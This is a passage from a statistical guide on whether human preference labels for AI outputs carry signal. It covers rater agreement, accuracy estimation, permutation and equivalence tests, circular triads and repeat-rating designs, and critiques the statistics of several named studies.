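| 52% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 66% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

Agreement is always lower than accuracy in this table, because a mistake by just one rater causes a disagreement. The labels in a dataset with 63% agreement may therefore be more than 63% accurate.

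The formula has a second solution. Raters who are right 25% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 75% of the time, so we need another reason to assume that raters beat chance. If agreement is below 50%, the formula has no solution. That happened in the family dispute described earlier, where two camps of raters agreed only 44% of the time because they disagreed about values.

Accuracy estimates are imprecise when agreement is near the chance level. With about 2,400 comparisons, an observed agreement of 52% has a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 54%. This corresponds to accuracies from 50% to 64%, or anything from pure guessing to a useful amount of skill.

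### Raters of unequal skill

If the raters differ in skill, it helps to work with each one's edge over guessing, 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flipper and 1 for someone who is always right. With independent errors, the agreement between raters i and j satisfies

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

Two raters give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine how accurate each of them is. Agreement of 63% could come from two raters who are each right 75% of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 63% of the time.

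Three raters provide three equations, which is enough. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the solution for computer classifiers, and it applies equally to people. Multiplying the equations for rater 1's two pairs and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

The following example ranks three raters by accuracy without gold labels. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 62% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. The left-hand sides of the three original equations are then 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Rater 1's squared edge is 0.24 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.32, so the edge is 0.57 and the accuracy is 0.78. Dividing 0.24 and 0.16 by 0.57 gives edges of 0.42 for rater 2 and 0.28 for rater 3, so their accuracies are 0.71 and 0.64.

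This method needs a lot of data. If each pair shared 1,000 comparisons, the 56% would be uncertain by about 3 points either way, and that alone could put rater 1's estimated accuracy anywhere from 73% to 90%. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) objects that the solution is not exact, because it can give irrational numbers, whereas a rater's score on a finite test must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. This is true of the score on a particular test, but it matters less when estimating a rater's long-run accuracy, where sampling error is usually much larger.

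The 1979 Dawid-Skene model extends the idea to any number of raters and categories. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, describes it as a model in which every item has a hidden true category and every rater has a table giving the probability of each label for each true category. Given an item's true category, the raters' labels are independent.

Researchers can fit the model iteratively. They might start by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculating each rater's table from it. They then use the tables to estimate how probable each answer is on every comparison, giving more weight to the better raters. They recalculate the tables from these probabilities and repeat both steps until the numbers barely change.

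For the three raters above, suppose rater 1 chooses output A and the other two choose B. Each vote has weight log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.28 for rater 1, 0.91 for rater 2 and 0.58 for rater 3. The votes for B outweigh the vote for A by 1.49 to 1.28, which gives a 55% probability that B is better. A simple majority vote would record B but not how close the decision was.

The tables can also represent a side preference. For example, a rater might pick the left-hand output 90% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. This rater is right 60% of the time if each side is better equally often. The model can separate the rater's strong preference for the left from their weak ability to tell which output is better.

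Paun and colleagues compared six models of this kind on four datasets. Models that described individual annotators generally did better, although those that estimated each annotator entirely separately could overfit to chance variation in small samples. A compromise is to pull the estimates for people with few labels towards the group average. Other versions let accuracy vary by item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds item difficulty to the model and suggests that the problems it addresses also arise in the ratings of human values that developers use to align language models. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, uses agreement between raters to estimate the pattern of label errors and then accounts for it in training.

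### When raters share their mistakes

All these estimates depend on independent errors. Let r be the correlation between the correctness of two votes on the same comparison, as in the design effect. For two equally accurate raters, agreement becomes

a = p² + (1 − p)² + 2rp(1 − p).

If two raters are each right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they agree on 66% of comparisons, but the formula for independent errors gives their accuracy as 79%. With a correlation of 0.26, raters who are right only half the time agree on 63% of comparisons. Raters with independent errors who are right 75% of the time agree equally often, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the two groups.

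In the earlier example of raters who all consult the same AI model, the formula converts their 76% agreement into an estimated accuracy of 86%. The 86% is how often they followed the AI's advice, but they were right only 50% of the time. Similarly, if most raters favour longer answers, the hidden "true category" in a Dawid-Skene model may be the longer answer, and the model will score raters by how reliably they pick it.

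In Wen and colleagues' data, pairwise agreement between experts was 55% to 63%. If their errors were independent, this would imply that each expert was right 66% to 75% of the time, and that the majority of five experts would be right on 78% to 90% of comparisons. The majority was actually right on 48.9%, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was 63%. The experts must therefore have shared many of their mistakes, which fits the finding that mathematical complexity often misled them.

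The problem also affects AI judges. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found that several models ranked survey answers almost identically. They noted that this could reflect shared errors, and then compared the models with human judges.

Agreement can still limit how accurate raters could be. If two equally skilled raters tend to be right on the same questions, their accuracy is at most the value from the formula for independent errors, because the correlation can only add to agreement. At 63% agreement, that limit is about 75%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a looser bound that also covers raters of unequal skill and questions with more than two answers. Average accuracy is at most the square root of average agreement, counting each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. For five raters with 63% pairwise agreement, the bound is 84%. Low agreement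 can therefore rule out high accuracy on questions with right answers, but there is no corresponding lower bound, so raters who agree often may still be inaccurate.

### When easy comparisons hide the hard ones

The formulas so far also assume that raters are equally accurate on every comparison. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider the opposite extreme, in which raters always agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones. If easy and hard items have the same mix of categories, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy.

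Suppose 40% of comparisons are obvious and raters label the other 60% at random. Two raters will agree on all of the obvious ones and about half of the rest, so they will agree on about 70% overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and kappa will be about 0.4. The formula that assumes uniform accuracy would convert 70% agreement into 82% accuracy. If raters are right on all the obvious comparisons, their true accuracy is about 70% overall and 50% on the hard ones. A researcher who reported 82% accuracy on the hard comparisons would be mistaking random labels for mostly correct ones.

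With two labels per comparison, the data cannot distinguish these situations, but with five the votes split differently:

| Vote | Every rater 82% accurate on every comparison | 40% obvious, 60% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 36% | 44% |
| 4–1 | 41% | 19% |
| 3–2 | 23% | 38% |

Pairwise agreement is 70% in both columns, but the mixture produces more unanimous votes and more near splits, with fewer votes in between. Reporting the full distribution of votes therefore preserves information that a single coefficient discards. Real data will rarely match either column exactly. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that their model is a simplification, since items may have several degrees of difficulty and people also make mistakes on easy ones.

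Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree still leaves chance agreements in the data. In the example, two raters agree on 700 of every 1,000 comparisons, but 300 of those agreements are coincidences. If the hard comparisons have right answers, 150 of the 700 agreed labels will be wrong. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that even when two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, a kappa of 0.8, up to 13.8% of the agreed labels could be coin flips, at 95% confidence. Five annotators who are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items have a lower kappa, about 0.64, but at most 5% of their unanimous labels are coin flips. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend leaving hard items out because they want a clean test set, but a study of hard comparisons needs those items.

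Researchers should instead report agreement separately for each level of difficulty, and should set the levels in advance without using the labels being tested. In the example, the overall 70% would become 100% on the obvious comparisons and 50% on the hard ones. Each level needs its own estimate of chance agreement, since ties and lopsided answers may be more common in some levels than in others, and its own sample size. If 600 of the comparisons are hard and two raters agree on exactly half of them, the confidence interval for agreement runs from 46% to 54%. Even if the raters' errors are independent, 54% agreement is compatible with 64% accuracy, so 600 comparisons with two labels each are too few to show that the raters were guessing.

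## Testing labels against random labelling

The chance level is an average, so any particular set of random labels can land above or below it. If two raters agree on 70% of 20 comparisons and the chance level is 54%, a researcher still needs to know how often random labels would produce at least that much agreement. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the labels many times and counting how often agreement in the shuffled data is at least as high as in the real data.

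### The permutation test

1. Before looking at the results, choose a statistic that should be high if the labels carry signal, such as pairwise agreement.
2. Calculate it for the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels in a way that destroys the signal in question and leaves everything else as it was.
4. Calculate the statistic again for the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Call the number of shuffles m.
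6. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, and call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The extra ones count the real dataset as one of the arrangements because, if the null model is true, it is another random arrangement, equally likely to come anywhere in the order. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that the obvious formula, b/m, produces too many false alarms. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%, when there is no signal.

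With 1,000 shuffles the error hardly matters for a single test, but b/m can still equal zero, and no correction for multiple testing can fix a p-value of zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, if 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 would get a p-value of zero by chance. A company that screens thousands of raters one at a time would have the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the add-one formula is exact, chiefly that no arrangement comes up twice. If arrangements can repeat, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, which is safer than understating it.

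Some cases are small enough to work out by hand. Suppose two raters judge the same 20 comparisons, with the outputs in the same left-right order for both. Rater 1 picks the left output 12 times, rater 2 picks it 14 times, and they agree on 14 comparisons.

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
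| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Expected agreement from the two raters' habits is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.35. Shuffling rater 2's labels leaves the totals alone and changes only how many of the 14 left choices coincide with rater 1's. There are 38,760 ways to place 14 left choices among 20 comparisons. Ten coincide in 4,620 of them, eleven in 672 and twelve in 28. The exact one-sided p-value is therefore 5,320 / 38,760, or about 0.14. (Adding one is unnecessary here because the full list already includes the real arrangement.)

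So two raters with these habits and no shared judgment would agree this often about one time in seven. Sixteen agreements would have given a p-value of 0.018. If the null model were fair coins, 14 agreements out of 20 would have a p-value of 0.058, because the raters' shared leaning to the left would count as evidence of signal. With the totals fixed, every common statistic depends on the same cell of the table, so using kappa instead of raw agreement doesn't change the result. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) also notes that, in a two-by-two table, a test of kappa amounts to a test of whether the two raters' labels are associated.

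### What to shuffle

Step 3 determines which null model the test uses. Anything the shuffle preserves can't count as signal, and anything it destroys can.

| Shuffle | What it preserves | What a low p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every label with a coin flip | None of the raters' habits | The labels are not coin flips, though habits alone could be the reason |
| Shuffle each rater's left and right choices across comparisons | Each rater's side preference and rate of ties | Raters share some response to the outputs |
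| Shuffle each rater's labels among comparisons between the same two source systems | Each rater's general liking for one system | Raters share a response to particular outputs, beyond liking one system |
| Shuffle the raters' names within each comparison | The vote on every comparison | Raters differ from one another in stable ways |

If each rater saw the outputs in a separately randomised order, the researcher should apply the side-preserving shuffle to the left and right choices. Each rater's own screen positions should then be used to convert the shuffled choices back into outputs before calculating agreement.

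Suppose two raters judge 400 comparisons between a newer and an older system. Neither favours the left or right position, each picks the newer system 280 times, and they agree on 244 comparisons (61%). The p-value against coin flips is below 1 in 100,000. If the shuffle preserves each rater's preference for the newer system, the chance level rises to 58% and the p-value to about 0.10. The raters clearly share a preference for the newer system, but there is little evidence that they agree about when its answer is worse. That shared preference may be all that matters for deciding which system to release. The stricter shuffle is more relevant to training a reward model, which has to score individual outputs.

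A researcher can preserve both habits by shuffling labels only within groups of comparisons that have the same rater, the same two systems and the same system on the left. However, each restriction makes the groups smaller. If a group contains only one comparison, or the rater made the same choice throughout, shuffling changes nothing and the group contributes no evidence.

*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social intelligence, shows how a weak null model can exaggerate the signal in a dataset's labels. Three annotators gave each comparison one of four labels, A, B, T or G. All three agreed on 39.2% of comparisons and all three differed on 8.3%. *SocialArena* compared these figures with uniform guessing, which would produce full agreement 6.25% of the time and full disagreement 37.5% of the time. But if the annotators chose A and B 45% of the time each and the other two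 labels 5% each, random labelling would produce full agreement 18% of the time and full disagreement 13.5% of the time. The observed full agreement would then be about twice the chance level instead of six times. The annotators probably do agree more than chance, but comparing their agreement with that produced by shuffling each annotator's own labels would measure the difference more fairly.

The fourth shuffle in the table tests whether raters differ consistently from one another. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) applied it to annotators' written explanations of their labels, shuffling the names attached to each item's explanations 5,000 times. Who wrote an explanation accounted for 3.9% of the variation in its features in one dataset and 12.9% in the other, compared with about 0.7% after shuffling. The p-value was 0.0002 for both, the lowest that 5,000 shuffles can give.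 Shuffling rater names on preference labels in the same way could reveal consistent differences in taste that a test of agreement may miss.

All of these shuffles should keep votes on the same prompt together if the votes depend on one another. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) found that shuffling labels freely across groups of related examples gave invalid p-values. To test whether raters favour one system overall, a standard method takes the difference between the two systems on each item, flips its sign at random and recalculates the average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out this method for human scores. With five votes per prompt, the researcher should flip the signs of all five together. If the correlation between votes on a prompt is 0.3, flipping them separately raises the risk of a false alarm from a nominal 5% to about 19%.

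When a rater ranks several outputs for the same prompt, the pairwise labels are not independent, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Random labelling should therefore reassign each ranking as a whole rather than shuffle its pairwise labels separately.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's tests

Maurice Kendall and B. Babington Smith devised two tests for paired comparisons in 1940. Both apply when raters compare every pair from a set of n items, such as several outputs for one prompt.

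The first uses the coefficient of agreement, u. If a is pairwise agreement, then

u = 2a − 1.

This coefficient is chance-corrected agreement with a chance level of 50%. R Documentation's *Kendall's Coefficient of Agreement* gives its minimum as −1/(m − 1) for an even number of raters, m. For ten raters that is −0.11, the value for the two equal camps in the family dispute.

Kendall's coefficient of agreement, u, can be tested by squaring the difference between the votes for the two sides of each pair of items and dividing by m, the number of judges. If the judges vote by coin flip, the result averages 1 per pair, and the sum over all pairs approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* gives the example of eight food critics who compare the importance of five factors in choosing a restaurant, which makes ten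 pairs. Here u is about 0.24, and the sum is 26.9, compared with an average of 10 for coin flips, which gives a p-value of 0.0027.

The test assumes that every rater judges every pair exactly once, which is rare in large preference datasets. It also compares the labels with fair coin flips, so a habit the raters share can produce a high u. A permutation test avoids both limitations, but u is still a convenient summary.

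The second test looks for circular triads within one rater's choices: the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three choices can come out in eight ways, of which two are circular, so a coin flipper produces circles in a quarter of all triples. Counting them doesn't require checking every triple. In a triple that isn't circular, exactly one item beats the other two, so if item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triads is

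T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistence, ζ (zeta), is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible, n(n² − 4)/24 for even n and n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n. It ranges from 0 to 1. Random choices give an average above 0, for example 0.5 for four items, 0.375 for six and 0.3 for eight.

One of Kendall and Babington Smith's examples was a dog choosing between six foods, and R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces the data. The dog's choices contain 5 circular triads out of 20 triples, so ζ is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. This is exactly the average for random choice, although a comment in the documentation calls it "moderate consistency". Four of the five circular triads arise because the dog chose apple over meat, and reversing that one choice would raise ζ to 0.875. A single set of six items is therefore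 weak evidence about a rater. A set of four is even weaker evidence, because random choices produce a perfectly consistent ranking 37.5% of the time.

Consistency of this kind isn't evidence of a signal about quality either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge who picks a ranking at random and answers every comparison from it will have no circular triads. They separately measured consistency within a run and stability between runs for three language models that ranked people for housing help or emergency care. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Conversely, *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes that people can agree closely on circular choices, giving high agreement (u) but low consistency (ζ).

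A low number of circles is also weak evidence that one scale of quality explains the choices, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with real circular preferences among four of them. The classical count detected the circularity 7.8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Their own test, which adds up the mismatch between the scale and the data across all comparisons, detected it 81.8% of the time. Part of the gain came from using numerical margins, which preference labels lack, since a version of the classical count that also used margins detected the circularity 49.6% of the time.

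*From Top-Right to User-Right* (Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík, 2024) reports both coefficients for a study in which people compared maps that placed town names in one of eight positions around each dot. Among the 225 people kept, u was 0.12, or 56% pairwise agreement, with a p-value reported as zero. The average ζ was 0.67, well above the 0.3 expected from random choice, but this was after excluding people with inconsistent answers.

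Bobák and colleagues then sorted the participants into three clusters:

| Cluster | People | u | Pairwise agreement | Average ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour positions directly above, below or beside the dot | 93 | 0.335 | 67% | 0.83 |
| Favour top, bottom and top right | 41 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.84 |
| Uncertain, leaning to top right | 91 | 0.021 | 51% | 0.44 |

The overall u combined two groups with definite but different tastes and a third group whose choices were much closer to random. Some of the agreement within clusters is an artefact, because grouping people by the similarity of their choices would raise agreement even if they all chose at random. The differences in ζ are more convincing, since the clustering didn't directly select for consistency.

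### When raters share no comparisons

Researchers sometimes give each rater different pairs to cover more items. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) did this with 130 short replies to each of three Russian propaganda claims. Five evaluators judged persuasiveness, emotional engagement and shareability, and each got a separate set of 170 pairs per claim.

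The study first ranked the replies by each evaluator's wins minus losses and measured how well the ranking matched the same evaluator's choices. The average match was 0.751, where 1 is perfect, which the study calls a large effect by conventional standards. But each reply appeared only two or three times per evaluator, so winning a single comparison raised its rank. Even random choices would match a ranking built from them fairly well. When the study shuffled each evaluator's choices 1,000 times, 34 of 45 cases beat the shuffled baseline at the 5% level. About two would do so by luck, so the evaluators were not choosing at random overall. The other 11 cases did not beat the baseline, which shows that the conventional standard was not a reliable way to judge whether choices differed from chance.

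The study fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each evaluator's choices and measured agreement between the five resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The average W was 0.329, and W was higher than for shuffled rankings in eight of nine cases. The chance level of W for m raters is 1/m, or 0.2 for five, although the study describes W = 0 as no concordance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains that a W of 0.51 is far above chance with four raters but close to chance with two. It converts W to the average correlation between pairs of rankings using (mW − 1)/(m − 1). On that scale, the evaluators' average W of 0.329 becomes 0.16, and their W of 0.237 for shareability becomes 0.05.

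### TASTE: ten designers and four image generators

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested their labels against random rankings before training a model on them, and they recommend a similar check for every new preference dataset. They recruited ten professional graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience and divided them into two panels of five. The designers compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four image generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, without knowing which generator had made which image.

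One panel judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and how well the image followed the prompt's colours, layout and text. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, a designer compared the four images in pairs, and the researchers converted the choices into a ranking.

Zhu and colleagues used three statistics. Kendall's tau is the share of image pairs that two designers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The majority share is the fraction of the panel that chose the winning image in a pair. The third statistic is how often the majority votes on a prompt form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

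| Statistic | Chance level | Range across the nine criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.103 to 0.224 |
| Average majority share | 68.75% | 72.3% to 76.7% |
| Prompts with a majority cycle | 21.1% | 6.2% to 15.0% |

*TASTE* mistakenly gives 0.625 as the chance level for the average majority share. That figure (20/32) is the probability that five random votes split 3–2. The paper's own appendix gives the correct distribution for five random votes, which has an average majority share of 68.75%, as calculated earlier. Using 68.75% cuts the designers' average advantage over chance from 11.6 percentage points to 5.4.

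The tests are unaffected, because they compared the whole distribution of votes with the correct distribution under random labelling. Zhu and colleagues report p-values below one in ten billion for every criterion. The test on majority shares appears to treat the six pairs from each prompt as independent, but pairs from one ranking are not. The conclusion holds without that test, because tau for colour harmony, the weakest criterion, is still about six standard errors above zero when each prompt is counted once.

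The designers therefore weren't ranking at random, but they didn't agree strongly. An average tau of 0.152 corresponds to pairwise agreement of about 57.6%. Agreement was highest, at 61%, on whether an image rendered the requested text correctly, the closest of the nine to a question with a right answer. Zhu and colleagues also drew samples of the same size from other datasets and found an average tau of 0.144 for people ranking sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for photo-style images.

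The null model also does not show what the designers agreed about. If all five liked one generator's work best, their rankings would easily agree more than random ones, even if they agreed on nothing specific to a prompt. A stricter test, which *TASTE* does not report, would shuffle each designer's complete rankings between prompts, preserving any general preference for a generator.

Zhu and colleagues used the votes to set a target for AI models. They describe 0.741 as the accuracy of one designer in predicting the majority of the other four, and call it a "leave-one-out" ceiling. Their formula, however, divides the larger number of votes by five, so the designer's own vote counts. The published vote splits are enough to calculate the real leave-one-out figure, with a 2–2 tie among the other four counted as half a match:

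| Vote | Coin flips | *TASTE* | Match with own vote counted | Match with own vote excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average for *TASTE* | | | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The last column is low for 3–2 votes because, for each designer in the majority, the other four split 2–2, and for each designer in the minority, the other four voted 3–1 the other way.

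The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the data matched the panel's majority 61.1% of the time, which they conclude is 13 points short of a single designer. When the designer's own vote is excluded from the majority, the model does about as well as a designer. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the model is scored against a majority of five votes and the designer against a majority of four, so a final comparison should score both against the same four votes. Still, most of the model's apparent room for improvement came from including each designer's own vote in the majority used to score that designer.

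### Whether the designers formed camps

Low agreement might mean that everyone shares a weak preference, or that the panel is split into camps with firm but different tastes. Zhu and colleagues argue that camps would produce more majority cycles than random rankings do. The designers' judgments produced fewer cycles than random rankings on all nine criteria, and significantly fewer on four, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers were not split into camps.

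A low cycle rate is not evidence against a split into two camps. Suppose three designers always rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two always rank them D, C, B, A. The larger camp wins every vote, so the majority ranking is always A, B, C, D, with no cycles. The same holds for any two internally consistent camps on a panel of five. Cycles need at least three different orders, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so a low cycle rate is evidence against that sort of three-way division.

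The observed agreement of 57.6% rules out two fully opposed camps of three and two designers. Every vote would then be 3–2, and only 40% of designer pairs would agree. Milder camps could still fit. If designers agreed 69% of the time within their camp and 50% across camps, overall agreement would again be 57.6%.

The results for individual designers are more informative. In the first panel, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria. If disagreement were spread evenly, this would happen to some designer about 5% of the time. In the second panel, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on three of four criteria. Zhu and colleagues treat this as the same pattern, but it would happen to some designer by chance about 75% of the time. Shuffling the designers' names within each prompt would properly test for stable differences between them, though it might not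 distinguish unusual taste from carelessness.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether camps among raters follow a known characteristic, such as age or nationality. It divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 suggests a shared perspective. It then shuffles the raters' demographic profiles, leaving each person's labels intact, and measures how often the resulting arbitrary groups score as high. The paper applies this test to safety ratings of chatbot conversations and offensiveness ratings of social media posts, and finds groups whose views differ significantly from those of the other raters.

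Their p-value formula needs two small corrections before reuse. It doesn't add one to the numerator and denominator, so it can return zero. It also uses whichever tail the result falls in, so keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of 2.5%.

### Testing labels that have no repeats

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so researchers can't measure agreement between annotators. They can still test whether anything about the outputs predicts the labels. If the labels are random, a model trained on some of them will do no better than chance on the rest.

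The procedure is a permutation test with a trained model inside it:

1. Divide the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training set and the held-out set. Put the two outputs of each comparison in random order.
2. Train a model to predict which output the rater chose, and record its accuracy on the held-out labels.
3. Shuffle all the labels and repeat the training and scoring from scratch.
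4. Do this m times, and calculate the p-value with the add-one formula.

The null model is that the labels are independent of the data, which is how *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) defines it for classifiers in general. The data should be divided by prompt so that the same output doesn't appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorising which outputs won, without learning anything that applies to new prompts. The earlier choices about shuffling apply here too. Shuffling within pairs of source systems prevents the model's ability to identify the system raters prefer from counting as evidence of signal.

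Training a large model thousands of times would take too much compute, but 19 runs on shuffled labels are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the lowest possible p-value is then 1/20. Another option, which takes less compute, is to train once on the real labels and shuffle only the held-out ones. According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), shuffling only the held-out labels tests whether this particular trained model beats chance, while retraining tests whether the training procedure can learn anything at all. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022), which describes software that offers both methods, considers the one without retraining a good approximation when all scoring uses unseen data. Researchers can also use shuffled labels as a control when they train a language model on preferences.

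Passing the test shows only that the labels are predictable, which can result from a shortcut such as choosing the longer response. To control for length, a researcher can record each label as "longer" or "shorter" and shuffle the labels only among comparisons with a similar difference in length. If the real labels are still more predictable than the shuffled ones, something besides a preference for length must explain the difference.

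A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be at fault. In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing AI judges and image scorers against the designers' majority votes. The best matched 54.3% of the votes and the worst 49.9%, which is no better than chance. Someone who had only one label per pair and relied on the worst scorer would have concluded that the labels were noise, but the designers' agreement with one another shows that they weren't.

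Noisy labels also make a good model look worse than it is. If the labels are 60% accurate and the model identifies the better output 70% of the time, with independent errors, it will match only 54% of held-out labels (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Even a perfect model would match only 60%. Reliably distinguishing 54% from chance takes about 1,200 held-out labels.

Researchers can check whether the test would detect a real signal by planting one of known strength. They can have a strong AI model label the same comparisons, reverse 40% of its labels at random, and run the whole test on the result. If the test misses the planted signal, then finding nothing in the human labels is little evidence that they are random. A null result on the human labels is stronger evidence when the test does detect the planted signal, though people may still be responding to something that the model can't detect.

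### When a test finds nothing

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that labels are random. In the example with 20 comparisons, the p-value was 0.14, but the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 48% to 85%. The data are compatible with two raters who agree only because both tend to choose the option on the left, and also with two raters who agree on most comparisons.

To show that a signal is absent or too weak to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which takes the presence of a meaningful signal as its null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses the smallest advantage over chance that would matter, say 5 percentage points of accuracy. The test must then reject both accuracy of 55% or more and accuracy of 45% or less. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

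If 505 of 1,000 independent labels match their gold labels, the 90% interval for accuracy runs from 47.9% to 53.1%, so the researcher can conclude that accuracy is within 5 points of chance. The expert panels in Wen and colleagues' study would fail this test, because the 90% interval for their 22 correct answers out of 45 runs from about 37% to 61%.

If accuracy really is 50%, these are the sample sizes that give an equivalence test an 80% chance of success:

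| Margin around 50% accuracy | Independent labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 210 |
| 5 points | about 860 |
| 2 points | about 5,400 |

Researchers have to choose the margin based on how the labels will be used, and before seeing the results, because almost any dataset will pass if the margin is wide enough. With enough data, labels can be detectably better than chance and still equivalent to it within the margin. In the earlier example, 51% of the 100,000 labels are right, which is better than coin flips but equivalent to them within a margin of 2 points.

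Agreement between raters is a poor basis for an equivalence test of accuracy, because two raters who are each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 50.5% of comparisons. Ruling out agreement that high takes about 62,000 comparisons with two labels each. Even then, the result would apply only to a signal that the raters share.

Accuracy can also be near 50% overall when labels are better than chance on some comparisons and worse than chance on others. For example, raters who are right on 70% of one kind of comparison and 30% of another will average 50% if the two kinds are equally common. An equivalence test on the whole set would correctly show that the labels are no better than chance on average, but it would not reveal the difference between the two kinds.

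## Asking the same rater twice

Raters who agree with one another half the time may be guessing, or they may hold firm but conflicting views. Showing each rater the same comparisons again helps distinguish the two cases, because a rater who is guessing will change about half of their labels, while one with firm views will change few.

### Separating noise from stable disagreement

Let w be the probability that a rater labels a comparison the same way twice, and b the probability that two different raters label it the same way. Suppose that raters must pick one output, that the researcher randomises the outputs' names and positions each time, and that nobody remembers an earlier answer. The variation in the labels then divides into three parts, which add up to 1:

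| Part of the variation | Size |
|---|---|
| Shared between raters | 2b − 1 |
| Stable but personal | 2(w − b) |
| Noise | 2(1 − w) |

If raters agree with one another on 60% of comparisons, the shared part of their labels is 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other 0.8 could be personal preference or noise, and agreement between raters can't separate the two. If the same raters repeat 80% of their own labels, half of the 0.8 is personal preference and half is noise, but if they repeat only 60%, all of it is noise.

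There are four combinations of high and low agreement:

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters agree at about the chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own labels | They share a stable response, which may be to quality, a shortcut or a common misconception | They have stable responses that differ, because of their values or how they read the question |
| Raters repeat at about the chance level | Something besides the outputs coordinated them, and it changed between showings | The labels are mostly noise, because the outputs are close or the raters are guessing |

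When the conditions above hold, raters who agree with one another must, on average, also repeat their own labels. They can agree without repeating their labels if everyone sees the outputs in one order the first time and in the reverse order the second time. The raters described earlier who pick the left-hand output 80% of the time would still agree with one another on 68% of comparisons, but would match their own earlier labels on only 32%. An update to an AI model that all the raters consult could have a similar effect.

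A rater can repeat most of their labels and still be inaccurate, as the probability puzzle showed, but low repeat agreement limits how accurate they can be. A rater who repeats 68% of their labels can be right at most 80% of the time, by the earlier formula for converting agreement into accuracy.

### Two equal camps

Suppose the family dispute described earlier has 100 raters, split evenly between the two camps. Of the 4,950 pairs of raters, 2,450 are in the same camp, so agreement is 49.5%. A hundred coin flippers would agree about as often. But if each rater sees ten comparisons again, the raters in the two camps will repeat all 1,000 of their earlier labels, while the coin flippers will repeat about 500.

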